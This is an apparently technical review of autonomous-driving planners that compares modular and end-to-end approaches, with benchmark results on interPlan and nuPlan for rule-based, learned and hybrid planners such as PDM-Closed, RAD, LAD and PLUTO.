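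Weng and colleagues give an example with manoeuvres that aren't rare. AD-MLP, a small network that receives data only about the car's own motion and not about other road users, had a collision rate of 0.20 percent on the full nuScenes test, lower than UniAD's 0.40 percent and VAD's 0.30 percent. On the 686 moments that involved turns or lane changes, AD-MLP's rate rose to 0.94 percent, while UniAD's was 0.15 percent and VAD's was 0.34 percent.

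### What a safety argument needs

Before a car drives without supervision, its developer usually prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough in stated conditions. Regulators may set a safety standard without prescribing a design. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, the goal is for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

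Mean time between failures is a common measure of safety. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) describes it as a comparison with the average human's accident rate, and adds that how safe is safe enough remains unsettled. Showing a low failure rate through test driving alone takes a long time. If the target were one serious crash per million kilometres, a developer would need to drive about three million kilometres without one to be 95 percent confident of meeting it. Strictly, the count restarts after each software change that could affect safety.

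Using separate components may reduce the testing needed. In a design that Mobileye described in 2024, three systems each produce a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake, and the car follows the majority. If each system is wrong once in a thousand decisions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. Engineers could then test each system to the one-in-a-thousand standard. The calculation fails if errors share a cause, such as heavy rain or an object that none of the systems has learned to recognise, and shared errors seem most likely in rare scenes.

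Engineers can also try to prove that a planner obeys a rule, such as always keeping enough distance to stop. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) discusses this kind of formal verification for modular systems, and interpretable cost maps and simulation for end-to-end systems. A proof about the planner depends on the perception system reporting the van.

### The developers' arguments

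#### GM

Agarwal (2026) argues in *Compound AI* for combining the two approaches. He directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, which is developing such a system. He writes that modular systems need little data and are easy to inspect and certify but adapt poorly to new places and rare scenes, and that end-to-end systems have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. GM's design trains a shared network end to end, has it output readable object tracks and maps, and adds hand-written limits on the final path.

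Agarwal gives no figures. The PARA-Drive experiments support part of his case, since learning to predict road users' movements made the planner safer. His claim that engineers can validate a modular system by testing its components is weaker. Kyber-E2E's planner lost most of its score when it had to rely on the system's own perception, so a good test result for the planner was a poor guide to how the whole car would perform. GM's path generator receives internal features as well as readable outputs, so engineers could find that the tracks are correct but the path is still bad. Agarwal's post covers what he calls "99% of everyday autonomous driving" and leaves the long tail to a companion post.

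#### Mobileye

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, have argued against pure end-to-end learning for a decade. Their 2016 paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, showed that in some cases end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training separate components. This theoretical result doesn't establish that driving is one of those cases.

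Their newer argument concerns rare scenes. In common scenes, several actions may be right, but the recording contains only one. Some drivers pass the van and others wait, so each example pushes the network in a partly random direction. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, calculate how this noise drowns out a rare scene that makes up a share p of the examples:

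signal / noise ≈ p × √(T × d)

T is the number of training steps and d is the number of input dimensions. Training needs a hundred times as many steps to keep the ratio constant when a scene becomes ten times rarer.

The formula comes from a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also borrow a scaling exponent of 0.1 from language models, which implies that cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10^20 times as much data. With the exponent of 0.188 that Zheng and colleagues measured for driving, it takes about 40 billion times as much. That is still impractical, but the estimate depends heavily on the exponent.

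The argument is strongest against collecting more driving data at random. By the same formula, making a rare scene ten times as common in the training data cuts the steps needed by a factor of 100. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that end-to-end learning can work, but criticize the strategy of simply adding data. A modular stack's detector also has to learn rare objects, although "this is a cone" is a less ambiguous label than one driver's choice of path.

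#### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, defended pure end-to-end learning in a post on 25 October 2025, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). He argues that human values are easier to learn from data than to write down. One of his examples, reported by Teslarati, is deciding whether to drive round a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. PDM-Closed's tendency to wait behind the van supports his argument. But human drivers also have bad habits. Mobileye gives the example of the rolling stop, in which drivers don't quite halt at a stop sign.

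Elluswamy also says that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined. Weng and colleagues came close to testing this when they removed the planner's access to the shared image features and gave it information only from the movement-prediction part of the network. The planner's collision rate was 0.97 percent when it received boxes and 0.14 percent when it received the internal features behind those boxes. This suggests that boxes lose useful information, but the test exaggerates the loss for a modular stack, which would also give its planner a map.

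In a passage quoted on the website qwagrox, Tesla's Elluswamy concedes that modular systems "may be easier to develop and debug in the beginning". He expects their complexity to cost more later, but Tesla has not published engineering costs that would show whether or when that happens.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, puts more weight on the cost of expansion. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he contrasts learned driving with hand-engineered components that need high-definition maps. Wayve says its system drove in more than 500 cities in a year without prior training on them. If so, it avoided much of the cost of mapping each one. But we can't infer from this what it would cost to show that the car can drive alone in those cities. IoT Insider reports that a trained driver still supervises from inside the car in Wayve's London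 service with Uber.

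## Can added modules make a simple rule-based planner competitive?

PDM-Closed needs no training, but it stops behind any obstacle that it cannot clear by shifting one metre sideways. On interPlan, the set of 80 edited scenes, it scores 42 out of 100, and the simpler planner IDM scores 31. Several teams have tried to raise these scores by adding modules. The additions below run roughly from simplest to most elaborate.

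| Addition | Added to | interPlan score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lane-change rule (MOBIL) | IDM | 31 | 31 |
| Larger sideways shifts | PDM-Closed | 42 | 52 |
| Candidate paths in the route's other lanes (SPDM) | PDM-Closed | 42 | 64 |
| A language model that picks the manoeuvre | PDM-Closed | 42 | 40 to 53 |
| Five changes to candidates, route and scoring (RAD) | PDM-Closed | 42 | 72 |
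| A small language-based planner (LAD) | RAD | 72 | 74 |

### One lane-change rule

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing designed MOBIL to work with models like IDM. The name is short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". MOBIL uses IDM to calculate how hard each affected driver would accelerate or brake before and after a lane change, and it allows the change if two conditions hold:

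a′ₙ ≥ −b_safe

(a′_c − a_c) + p × [(a′ₙ − aₙ) + (a′ₒ − aₒ)] > threshold

Here c is the car, n is the driver who would be behind it in the new lane, and o is the driver behind it now. A prime marks the acceleration after the change. The first condition limits how hard driver n has to brake. In the second, p sets how much other drivers' losses count against the car's own gain.

Suppose the street has two lanes in the same direction, and the car is doing 8.3 m/s with the van 30 metres ahead. IDM would brake at 0.7 m/s² in the current lane and accelerate at 0.5 m/s² in an empty one, so changing lanes gains 1.2 m/s². A driver 20 metres behind in the next lane, doing 10 m/s, would have to brake at about 1.1 m/s². With a limit of 3 m/s², MOBIL allows the change. If that driver were only 10 metres behind, they would have to brake at 4.4 m/s², so MOBIL would rule out the change.

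On a two-way street, MOBIL has no second lane in the car's direction to compare, so the car still waits behind the van. Hallgarten and colleagues found that adding MOBIL to IDM left scores at zero in the nudging, overtaking and crash scenes. Scores rose by 21 points in construction zones but fell by a total of 21 across the three kinds of lane-change scene, so the average did not change.

MOBIL got the car into its target lane in 52 percent of the lane-change scenes, but collisions lowered its score. MOBIL predicts that the driver behind will brake as IDM would, but interPlan's assertive drivers brake later. Hallgarten and colleagues also note that a single yes-or-no rule omits matching speed to a gap in advance, influencing the driver behind, and aborting a change that is going wrong.

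### More candidate paths

PDM-Closed already chooses between paths, so another option is to give it better paths to choose from. *AGENTS-LLM* lists an interPlan score of 51.9 for its version of PDM-Closed, which allows larger shifts from the centre line.

*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* extends PDM-Closed into a planner called SPDM, which keeps the original 15 candidates and adds paths along every lane of the route. On each added path, the speed follows a cubic curve that starts at the car's current speed and acceleration and levels off at one of five target speeds. Unlike IDM, the curve doesn't account for the vehicle ahead. The scoring function rejects the paths that would hit something.

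| Number of candidates | PDM-Closed on interPlan | SPDM on interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | Not reported | 50 |
| 30 | Not reported | 59 |
| 60 | 43 | 64 |

The planner scored one point higher with 60 candidates in the car's own lane than with 15. With 60 candidates that included other lanes, it scored 22 points higher. On Val14, the set of ordinary nuPlan scenes, its score fell by 0.7 points with reactive traffic and 1.4 with replayed traffic.

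The same paper also tested whether better forecasts would help. On Val14's ordinary scenes with replayed traffic, replacing PDM-Closed's constant-speed forecasts with the road users' actual future movements raised its score only from 92.8 to 93.8. The constant-speed forecasts do matter on interPlan, where removing them cut the score from 42 to 31. Perfect forecasts could not be tested there because the other cars react to the planner and have no fixed future.

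### A language model that picks the manoeuvre

Lanes on the route all run in the car's own direction, so SPDM probably has no path through the oncoming lane. Hallgarten and colleagues had tried a different addition in 2024, which did include one. Once a second, their system does the following:

1. Software describes the scene in text, including nearby objects, the car's motion and the route.
2. It lists the manoeuvres that are possible at that moment, out of five: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake the obstacle, or stop and wait.
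3. A language model picks one.
4. Each manoeuvre stands for a centre line and a sideways offset. PDM-Closed generates its usual candidates around that line and chooses among them, ten times a second.

Hallgarten and colleagues tried two sizes of Meta's Llama, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. None of these language models had training on driving scenes.

| Who picks the manoeuvre | Overall | Nudge | Overtake | Construction | Accident | Jaywalkers | Lane changes (low / medium / high traffic) |
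|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (PDM-Closed) | 42 | 74 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 62 / 62 / 62 |
| Llama-7B | 53 | 93 | 28 | 27 | 20 | 48 | 81 / 48 / 80 |
| Llama-13B | 48 | 82 | 19 | 36 | 10 | 48 | 71 / 40 / 77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 25 | 9 | 52 | 0 | 48 | 76 / 34 / 69 |

Llama-7B got past about two more overtaking scenes and two crash sites. GPT-3.5 had the best score in construction zones and by far the worst at nudging, where PDM-Closed does well on its own. The smaller Llama's five-point lead over the larger one amounts to four or five scenes, too few to show much about the effect of model size.

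None of the three models improved the jaywalker score, which is 48 in every row, even though "stop and wait" was one of the available actions. Hallgarten and colleagues had given the pedestrian at a bus stop as an example of a scene that calls for a language model's knowledge of the world.

They also found that the models often switched between overtaking and waiting, which left the car stuck behind the obstacle, and often chose manoeuvres that contradicted their own analysis of the scene. PDM-Closed had no collisions in the lane-change scenes, but the versions with a language model collided in 13 to 23 percent of them.

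The gain may come more from the longer list of paths than from how the model chooses among them. Larger shifts alone raised PDM-Closed to 52, and SPDM reached 64 by using the ordinary scoring function to choose between lanes. Nobody seems to have run a control in which a simple rule chooses among the same five manoeuvres.

#### Language models that output the path

Hallgarten and colleagues also removed the rule-based planner. Following the approach of GPT-Driver, an earlier system with strong open-loop results, they fine-tuned the same three models on 600 ordinary nuPlan scenes to write out the car's positions for the next eight seconds. The fine-tuned models scored 16, 17 and 22 on interPlan. All three scored zero in every scene with an obstacle or a jaywalker, because they had learned to output a straight line with a changing speed.

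#### A later test

These were early models, and current ones are far more capable. The closest recent test is *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which adds a language model's decisions to plain IDM. In its test scenes, the right response depends on what things mean as well as where they are, and in some scenes the car has to respond to a horn. On a scale from 0 to 1, IDM scored 0.353 by itself and 0.389 with the language model, averaged over three runs. A version that prioritized stopping cut one penalty from 0.57 to 0.15, but the car made so little progress that the overall score fell to 0.309.

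That is a small gain from a low base. But IDM cannot leave the centre line, so it may have been unable to carry out good decisions from the language model. The same experiment with a more flexible planner would be more informative.

### RAD's five changes to PDM-Closed

RAD, the rule-based planner that Ghosh and colleagues published in March 2026, starts from PDM-Closed and changes it in five ways.

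**A new route search at every step.** PDM-Closed fixes its lines at the start of a scene. RAD recalculates them from the car's current state sₜ and the map M:

Γₜ = GraphSearch(sₜ, M)

A car that has swerved around something therefore gets lines that start from where it now is.

**Neighbouring and oncoming lanes.** RAD adds the centre lines to the left and right, and those of lanes for oncoming traffic:

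Γ = {own lane} ∪ {left, right} ∪ {oncoming}

It then runs IDM along each line with several sideways shifts, as PDM-Closed does along one.

**Stored human manoeuvres.** Ghosh and colleagues grouped the human paths in nuPlan's training set by similarity and kept a typical path from each group. RAD rotates and shifts these paths to the car's position and adds them all to the candidates. Some are swerves that don't follow any centre line. RAD doesn't train a network, but this part depends on recorded driving.

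**Distance to the goal.** The planner measures how far each candidate would leave the car from its destination, in a straight line, and adds the result to PDM-Closed's score:

J_RAD = J_PDM + w × ‖p_T − g‖

p_T is the car's position at the end of the candidate path, and g is the goal. The planner picks the highest score, so w must be negative, or RAD would favour paths that lead away from the goal. The paper calls the total a cost in one place but maximises it in another, and does not give a value for w.

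**Relaxed rules when the way is blocked.** When the planner detects a blockage, it switches to lower penalties for leaving the drivable area and driving against traffic. Ghosh and colleagues do not state how the planner detects a blockage or how much it lowers the penalties.

### The parked van with PDM-Closed and with RAD

Suppose the car has stopped behind a van in the middle of its lane on a two-way street, and the oncoming lane is empty. PDM-Closed considers only three paths, and none of them clears the van. All its candidate trajectories therefore keep the car stationary, so it stays behind the van whichever one the planner picks.

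RAD also has the oncoming lane's centre line. A candidate along that line, accelerating from rest at 1.5 m/s², covers about 12 metres in the four seconds that PDM-Closed simulates. The first column of scores in the table below uses PDM-Closed's formula, the second relaxes the direction penalty, and the third also includes distance to a goal 100 metres ahead. The relaxed multiplier of 0.9 and the goal weight of −0.005 per metre are invented because the real values are unpublished.

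| Candidate | PDM-Closed's formula | Direction rule relaxed | Goal term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 |
| Pass in the oncoming lane | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.44 = 0.46 |

With only the new line added, the car still waits, because the old formula scores waiting 0.08 higher than moving. The car moves once the rule is relaxed as well. The goal term then widens moving's lead over waiting slightly, by 0.06.

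The scene is harder if an oncoming car is 70 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s. Pulling out, passing a six-metre van and returning takes perhaps 25 metres, or nearly six seconds from rest. After four seconds the two cars are still 18 metres apart and a little over a second from collision, so the candidate gets the full safety score even though the cars would meet before the overtake was finished.

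If RAD keeps PDM-Closed's four-second look-ahead, it could start an overtake that it cannot complete, detect the problem a second or two later and have to stop partly in the oncoming lane. Huawei's Kyber-E2E reduces this risk by requiring a long clear gap before it pulls out. In nuPlan, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the oncoming cars and makes them brake for a car in their lane, so the mistake may cause fewer collisions in the benchmark than on a real road.

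### Where the gain comes from

Ghosh and colleagues report two ablations, which are tests that add one part at a time. They used scenes outside the benchmark sets.

| Version, on ordinary nuPlan scenes | Score |
|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.75 |
| With a new route search at every step | 93.92 |
| With stored human manoeuvres as well | 94.40 |
| With neighbouring lanes as well | 94.51 |

| Version, on further interPlan scenes | Score |
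|---|---|
| RAD without the last two changes | 84.31 |
| With distance to the goal | 90.22 |
| With relaxed rules as well | 92.99 |

Neighbouring lanes add only 0.11 points in the first test, but ordinary scenes seldom need them. The second test's baseline already includes them, so neither test measures how much they help when a lane is blocked. SPDM provides some evidence, because it added little besides neighbouring lanes. It gained 22 points on interPlan, compared with 30 for all of RAD's additions combined.

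The scenes in the second test must also be easier than the main 80, since RAD scores 93 on them and 72 on the benchmark. The last two changes added nearly nine points on the second test, but they might add more or less on the main set.

Better lane changes alone cannot explain the rise from 42 to 72. PDM-Closed already scores about 62 in the 30 lane-change scenes for driving smoothly in the wrong lane, so perfect scores there would add only 14 points to the overall score. Perfect scores in the jaywalker scenes would add another 6.5. At least nine points of the 30-point rise must come from scenes with an obstacle in the lane.

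### How RAD compares with learned planners

On the 80 scenes, no purely learned planner scores close to 72. *World Models as Adversaries* lists 43 for PLUTO and 46 for its own planner, AWM-Planner, which was trained against simulated drivers who try to cause trouble. Both score slightly higher than PDM-Closed without additions, which gets 42 and so loses its lead over learned planners on this set.

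The lead depends on the choice of scenes, however. The same table has results for the full interPlan collection, which Ghosh and colleagues count as 335 scenes in their work-zone paper:

| Planner | 80 scenes | Full interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 70 |
| Flow Planner (learned) | 35 | 62 |
| AWM-Planner (learned) | 46 | 59 |
| PLUTO (learned) | 43 | 58 |
| PDM-Hybrid (hybrid) | 26 | 42 |

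Without any additions, PDM-Closed beats every learned planner on the full set. The change of scenes raises its score by 28 points, almost as much as RAD gains from its five changes, so scores on the two versions can't be compared.

The PDM-Hybrid score in the table may be unreliable. PDM-Hybrid follows PDM-Closed's plan in closed loop, so the two should score almost the same, but they are 28 points apart on the full set. The researchers may have run PDM-Hybrid incorrectly. PDM-Closed's score of 42 on the 80 scenes does match the original test.

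RAD's lead is less clear on Test14-hard, the nuPlan scenes in which PDM-Closed did worst. With reactive traffic, RAD scores 80.5 and PDM-Closed scores 75.2. But Hagedorn and colleagues measured 85 for CaRL, the planner trained by reinforcement learning. Ghosh and colleagues left CaRL out of their comparison because it outputs steering and acceleration directly instead of a path. Despite this difference, CaRL drives the same scenes and is scored the same way.

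### LAD and what language adds to it

Ghosh and colleagues also built LAD, a learned planner based on a small language model with 600 million parameters. Like RAD, it receives exact positions and a map. The network from PlanTF, an earlier learned planner, encodes each lane and object as a list of numbers. Small adapters convert those lists into the form in which the language model receives words.

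When the model reaches a planning marker, another small network scores a fixed list of stored paths and outputs the highest-scoring one. The marker can come directly after the scene or after a short template sentence that gives the type of scene and the manoeuvre. LAD can therefore always produce a plan, with or without text, which keeps it fast enough to drive in closed loop.

During training, the target for stored path k depends on its distance from the human's path v*:

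yₖ = exp(−‖vₖ − v*‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖vⱼ − v*‖²)

If three stored paths are at squared distances of 0, 1 and 4 from the human's path, their targets are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A path that nearly matches the human's gets partial credit, whereas an all-or-nothing target would count it as wrong.

LAD scores 40 on interPlan and 70.8 on Test14-hard. Its ablation on Test14-hard starts from PlanTF:

| Version | Score |
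|---|---|
| PlanTF | 61.6 |
| With 128 moving road users instead of 32 | 59.7 |
| With static objects such as cones and barriers | 68.5 |
| With the plan marker | 68.9 |
| With the language model and questions about driving | 69.8 |
| With descriptions of the car's own manoeuvre (LAD) | 70.8 |

About seven of the nine points gained come from giving the planner the positions of cones and barriers. The two language steps together add 1.9. PlanTF's poor results at blocked lanes look less like a failure of learning, since the version Ghosh and colleagues started from had no input for the objects blocking those lanes.

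The language steps also change what the network trains on, so the table does not separate the benefit of that training from the benefit of writing a sentence while driving. Ghosh and colleagues cut the sentences short at random during training and saw no drop in performance. This result is useful for speed and suggests that the plan depends little on the text.

### What RAD-LAD's two extra points mean

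In RAD-LAD, the learned planner proposes and the rules choose. A small network first corrects LAD's chosen path v̂, using the path itself and h, the language model's internal state at the plan marker:

ṽ = v̂ + r(h, v̂)

The correction r starts at zero, and training adjusts it to bring the path closer to the human's. RAD then adds the corrected path and offset copies of it to its other candidates, and scores them all. RAD-LAD scores 74 on interPlan, compared with 72 for RAD.

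A two-point difference in the average score over 80 scenes is a total of 160 points. Two scenes could account for all of it if one rose from zero to 100 and the other from zero to 60. Four lane changes that now reach the target lane could also account for it. Both scores are rounded, so the real difference could be anywhere from one point to three.

A planner that scores 96 in three-quarters of the scenes and zero in the rest averages 72, with a standard error of about 4.7 points. Comparing the two planners scene by scene is a more sensitive test, but a difference this small could still be due to chance. If RAD-LAD succeeded in two scenes where the other planner failed, and the reverse never happened, two equally good planners would produce a result that favourable to RAD-LAD a quarter of the time. The 30-point gap between PDM-Closed and RAD is far too large to dismiss as chance.

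Ghosh and colleagues argue that LAD helps more on interPlan than on Test14-hard because interPlan's scenes need more interpretation. But the 0.8-point gain on Test14-hard, over about 280 scenes, is equivalent to about two complete scenes, which is about the same as the gain on interPlan. On ordinary driving, RAD-LAD scores 92.35 and RAD scores 92.31.

Even a solid gain would not show that language was responsible, because any good learned planner would supply RAD with paths that it lacks. A fair control would be to add plain PlanTF to RAD, with static objects included in PlanTF's input.

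### Is most of the difficulty geometric?

Ghosh and colleagues conclude from RAD's results that much of the difficulty in these benchmarks is geometric, meaning that the planner needs to change lanes or get around an obstacle rather than interpret what people intend. SPDM supports this conclusion, since a different team got most of the same gain by adding lanes.

The conclusion applies better to the benchmarks than to real driving. A crash site in interPlan consists of stationary boxes, and a planner can pass it without identifying it as a crash. nuPlan's records leave out open van doors and hand signals, so a planner can't use these cues even if it could interpret them. If a benchmark omits most of the information that needs interpreting, the remaining difficulty will be mostly geometric.

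Even with RAD's relaxed rules, a planner still needs to interpret why a vehicle has stopped, because one that goes round every stationary vehicle would also use the oncoming lane to pass a queue at a red light. RAD evidently does not do this often, since its score did not fall on Val14, which contains plenty of ordinary traffic. But a scene lasts only 15 seconds, and some queues last much longer.

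Pedestrians are the other exception, because none of RAD's five changes makes the car slow down for someone who might step out. *World Models as Adversaries* built a separate set of 80 scenes with pedestrians crossing the road, excluding scenes dominated by cones or stopped vehicles. PDM-Closed scored 46 on this set, which is higher than any learned planner in the table but less than half the maximum. Extra lanes are unlikely to help much in these scenes.

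### Did the designers fit RAD to the benchmark?

RAD adds code for known failures of PDM-Closed. Test14-hard consists of the scenes where PDM-Closed performed worst, and interPlan's obstacle and lane-change scenes need manoeuvres that PDM-Closed lacks. A planner that adds those manoeuvres will do well on both benchmarks.

Ghosh and colleagues reply that RAD also improved on PDM-Closed in ordinary scenes, raising the Val14 score from 92.12 to 92.31. Over 1,118 scenes, that 0.19-point gain is equivalent to raising about two scenes from 0 to 100. Another table in their supplement gives PDM-Closed's score as 93.20, which would make RAD 0.89 points worse. The higher figure is close to PDM-Closed's score with replayed traffic, so the tables probably mix results from tests with replayed and reactive traffic. New rules can easily make a planner worse at scenes it already handled, but on either figure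 RAD's additions did little harm to everyday driving.

Their comparison with human drivers has a similar problem, because it sets a human score from replayed traffic against planner scores from reactive traffic. On Test14-hard, they put PDM-Closed 10.8 points below the human score of 86 and RAD 5.4 below. With reactive traffic, the recorded human paths score 69, below both planners, because the paths stay fixed even when the other cars behave differently.

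The more serious worry is that we don't know how RAD would do in a kind of scene its designers did not have in mind. Neither good scores on ordinary driving nor the ablations, which used more scenes from the same benchmarks, show this. PDMLite-F2D's high score in *Fail2Drive* had the same limitation. A fair test would require freezing the planner before choosing the scenes.

### Real work zones, other traffic and imperfect perception

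The reconstructed American work zones would be such a test. All four of RAD's developers also worked on them, but their work-zone paper cites RAD without including it among the planners tested. PDM-Closed, which was tested, scored 53.

RAD might do better because it could move to an open neighbouring lane. But if that lane's centre line on the map leads through a gap between cones into the closed area, RAD could do worse. Under the stricter of the two scoring rules, it would get no credit for the scene if it entered the closed lane.

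RAD's published results also come from traffic that runs on IDM. PDM-Closed, which does not change lanes, lost points in heavy traffic when Hagedorn and colleagues replaced IDM with a learned model. RAD does change lanes, so it relies more on how the driver behind responds. RAD's speed is also unknown. It scores many more candidates than PDM-Closed, but the paper gives timings for LAD and other learned planners and not for RAD.

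Ghosh and colleagues also haven't run RAD on the output of a real perception system. They tested it in nuPlan, which supplies exact positions, and chose nuPlan over CARLA because CARLA lacks recorded human driving. Perception errors could hurt RAD more than PDM-Closed, the planner it replaces. If a detector reports a vehicle that isn't there, PDM-Closed stops unnecessarily. RAD may treat the lane as blocked, relax its rules and pull into the oncoming lane. It then depends on the detector to find approaching cars at long range, which Kyber-E2E's main detector could not do.

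## What do hand-written checks add to a learned policy?

In many hybrid planners, including RAD-LAD, a network proposes a path and hand-written rules make the final choice. This design raises scores and reduces collisions in most published tests, but the same rules made the driving worse on one set of delivery-vehicle recordings.

### Propose, simulate and rank

Cheng, Chen and Chen (2024), in *PLUTO*, describe a planner that chooses a path in five steps:

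1. A network receives the map and the exact positions of road users. It combines each nearby lane's centre line with 12 learned speed patterns, and outputs a path and a confidence for every combination. Three lines would give 36 candidates.
2. The planner keeps the 20 candidates with the highest confidence.
3. It simulates how the car would follow each of them, as PDM-Closed does.
4. A hand-written scorer grades the simulated motion on progress, comfort and traffic rules. It excludes any candidate that would cause a collision, judging by the network's forecasts of where others will go.
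5. The planner outputs the candidate with the highest final score:

final score = rule score + 0.3 × confidence

A safety check can also trigger an emergency stop.

Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s and the delivery van is parked half on the pavement 30 metres ahead. The confidences below are invented, and the rule scores use PDM-Closed's formula.

| Candidate | Confidence | Distance covered | Rule score | Final score |
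|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the van | 0.6 | 40 m | 0, because it clips the mirror | Excluded |
| Pass with more room | 0.1 | 40 m | 1 | 1 + 0.03 = 1.03 |
| Brake behind the van | 0.3 | 25 m | 0.84 | 0.84 + 0.09 = 0.93 |

The network alone would have steered the car into the mirror. With the checks, the car passes safely on the path that the network gave the lowest probability of the three. If the network had not generated that path, the car would have braked behind the van.

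### What PLUTO gains from its checks

The clearest comparison comes from the reconstructed American work zones, where Ghosh and colleagues ran PLUTO with and without its rule-based part.

| Traffic | Score, network only | Score with checks | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 32.7 | 57.5 | 10.5% → 4.7% |
| Reactive | 40.3 | 59.7 | 6.8% → 1.6% |
| No moving road users | 31.0 | 62.2 | 9.6% → 0.8% |

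With replayed traffic, the number of scenes with a collision fell from about 54 to 24 out of 512. Some of the gain in score may come from the scorer's resemblance to nuPlan's grading formula, an advantage PDM-Closed shares. That resemblance explains the drop in collisions less well, because the formula's weights don't affect what counts as a collision.

PLUTO with checks outscored PDM-Closed by 57.5 to 53.0 but collided in about twice as many scenes. PLUTO followed the human driver's route between the queue and the cones at the Chicago site where PDM-Closed barely moved. It went into the wrong lane at the lifting platform in Charlotte, as Diffusion Planner did.

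The checks did less to keep the car out of closed lanes. Under the strict rule, which permits only the lanes the human driver used, PLUTO left the permitted area in 23.4 percent of scenes without checks and 17.8 percent with them. Under the lenient rule, which permits every mapped lane, the figures were 4.3 and 1.2 percent. The checks probably helped less with closed lanes because the scorer's map shows them as ordinary road.

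#### Results on nuPlan's hard scenes

Cheng and colleagues tested PLUTO only on ordinary nuPlan scenes. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported the Test14-hard figures in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, which introduced Diffusion Planner. They reran PLUTO with its checks switched off, and added to their own planner an existing scoring module that also tries shifted copies of the network's path.

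| Planner | Replayed traffic, without → with rules | Reactive traffic, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 70.0 → 80.1 | 59.7 → 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 → 78.9 | 69.2 → 82.0 |
| GameFormer | 7.1 → 68.7 | 6.7 → 67.1 |

The rules help both PLUTO and Diffusion Planner more when the surrounding cars run on IDM, where imitation planners are weakest. However, the results table lists 76.88 as PLUTO's score in reactive traffic on both the hard set and the ordinary Val14 scenes. PLUTO's developers report 92.06 on Val14, so that entry is probably a copying error. If the hard-set entry were wrong instead, PLUTO's 17-point gain would be wrong too.

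GameFormer's rules include an optimiser that reshapes the network's path rather than just choosing one, and the planner can hardly drive without it. STR2, the very large network that leads on Val14, scores only 8.8 there without its rule-based module. A hybrid planner's high score may therefore be a poor measure of how well its network drives.

#### The network's opinion still matters

Cheng and colleagues also tested ranking the network's 20 best paths by the rules alone, using 280 ordinary scenes. Higher values are better in every column.

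| How PLUTO picks a path | Overall | Collision score | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence only | 91.7 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 91.3 |
| Rule score only | 90.6 | 96.8 | 80.3 | 98.4 |
| Both | 93.6 | 98.4 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

When the rules alone choose the path, the car gets further but brakes and steers more harshly. It also does slightly worse on collisions than with the network alone, although the 0.8-point difference is about two of the 280 scenes. Adding the network's confidence restores most of the lost comfort. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to more frequent emergency stops.

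#### A case where the rules made driving worse

Zheng and colleagues also collected 200 hours of driving by a small delivery vehicle, about one metre wide, that often uses bicycle lanes. They retrained the learned planners on this data and adjusted the vehicle's dimensions. PLUTO scored 87.8 without its checks and 83.5 with them. With the checks, its collision score also fell, from 92.7 to 89.0.

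They blame designs tailored to nuPlan. PLUTO's scorer came from PDM-Closed, which engineers built for a full-sized car in car lanes. PDM-Closed scored only 81 on these recordings. The grading still used nuPlan's rules, so a scorer that resembles the grading formula does not guarantee a better grade. Hand-written checks can overfit to one setting, as a network can.

### Using the rules only in training

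A check that runs while the car drives needs a list of objects and usually a map, and an end-to-end policy may have neither. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) moves the rules into training instead. Its network learns from paths driven by humans and from rule-based scores for a range of candidate paths, with a separate output for each rule. When driving, the network predicts those scores from sensor data and uses them to pick a path. Hydra-MDP won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge.

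Its successors kept the idea and refined the scores. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) added traffic lights, lane keeping and a broader measure of comfort to the rules. DriveSuprim, the 2026 policy that ranks 8,192 paths in two stages, deals with a problem that pass-or-fail rules create. If the safety limit is 0.95 seconds from a collision, a path at 0.94 seconds gets a label of 0 and a nearly identical path at 0.96 seconds gets 1. Yao and colleagues soften such labels with the estimate s of a second copy of the network, whose parameters are a running average of the first:

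soft label = y + (s − y), with the change limited to ±δ

If the rule labels a path y = 0, the second copy estimates 0.4, and δ is 0.15 (an invented value), the label becomes 0.15. The network then gets a smaller penalty for being unsure about a borderline path.

DriveSuprim scores 93.5 on NAVSIM, against 94.8 for human drivers. Its score benefits from training on the same rules that grade the test. On Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test in CARLA, it has a driving score of 83.0 and succeeds on 60 percent of routes.

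#### What this gains and loses

The main gain is that the car doesn't need an exact list of objects while driving. The network can also use details that a bounding box leaves out, such as a van's open doors, if they helped predict the scores in training. But the training scenes still need exact object positions, because the rules cannot score a path without them.

A hand-written scorer with a correct object list will always reject a path through a parked van. A learned policy without this check only estimates whether the path is safe, and the estimate is least reliable in scenes unlike its training data, where a check would be most useful. PLUTO's engineers can also change a rule by editing the scorer, whereas a policy without a scorer has to be retrained.

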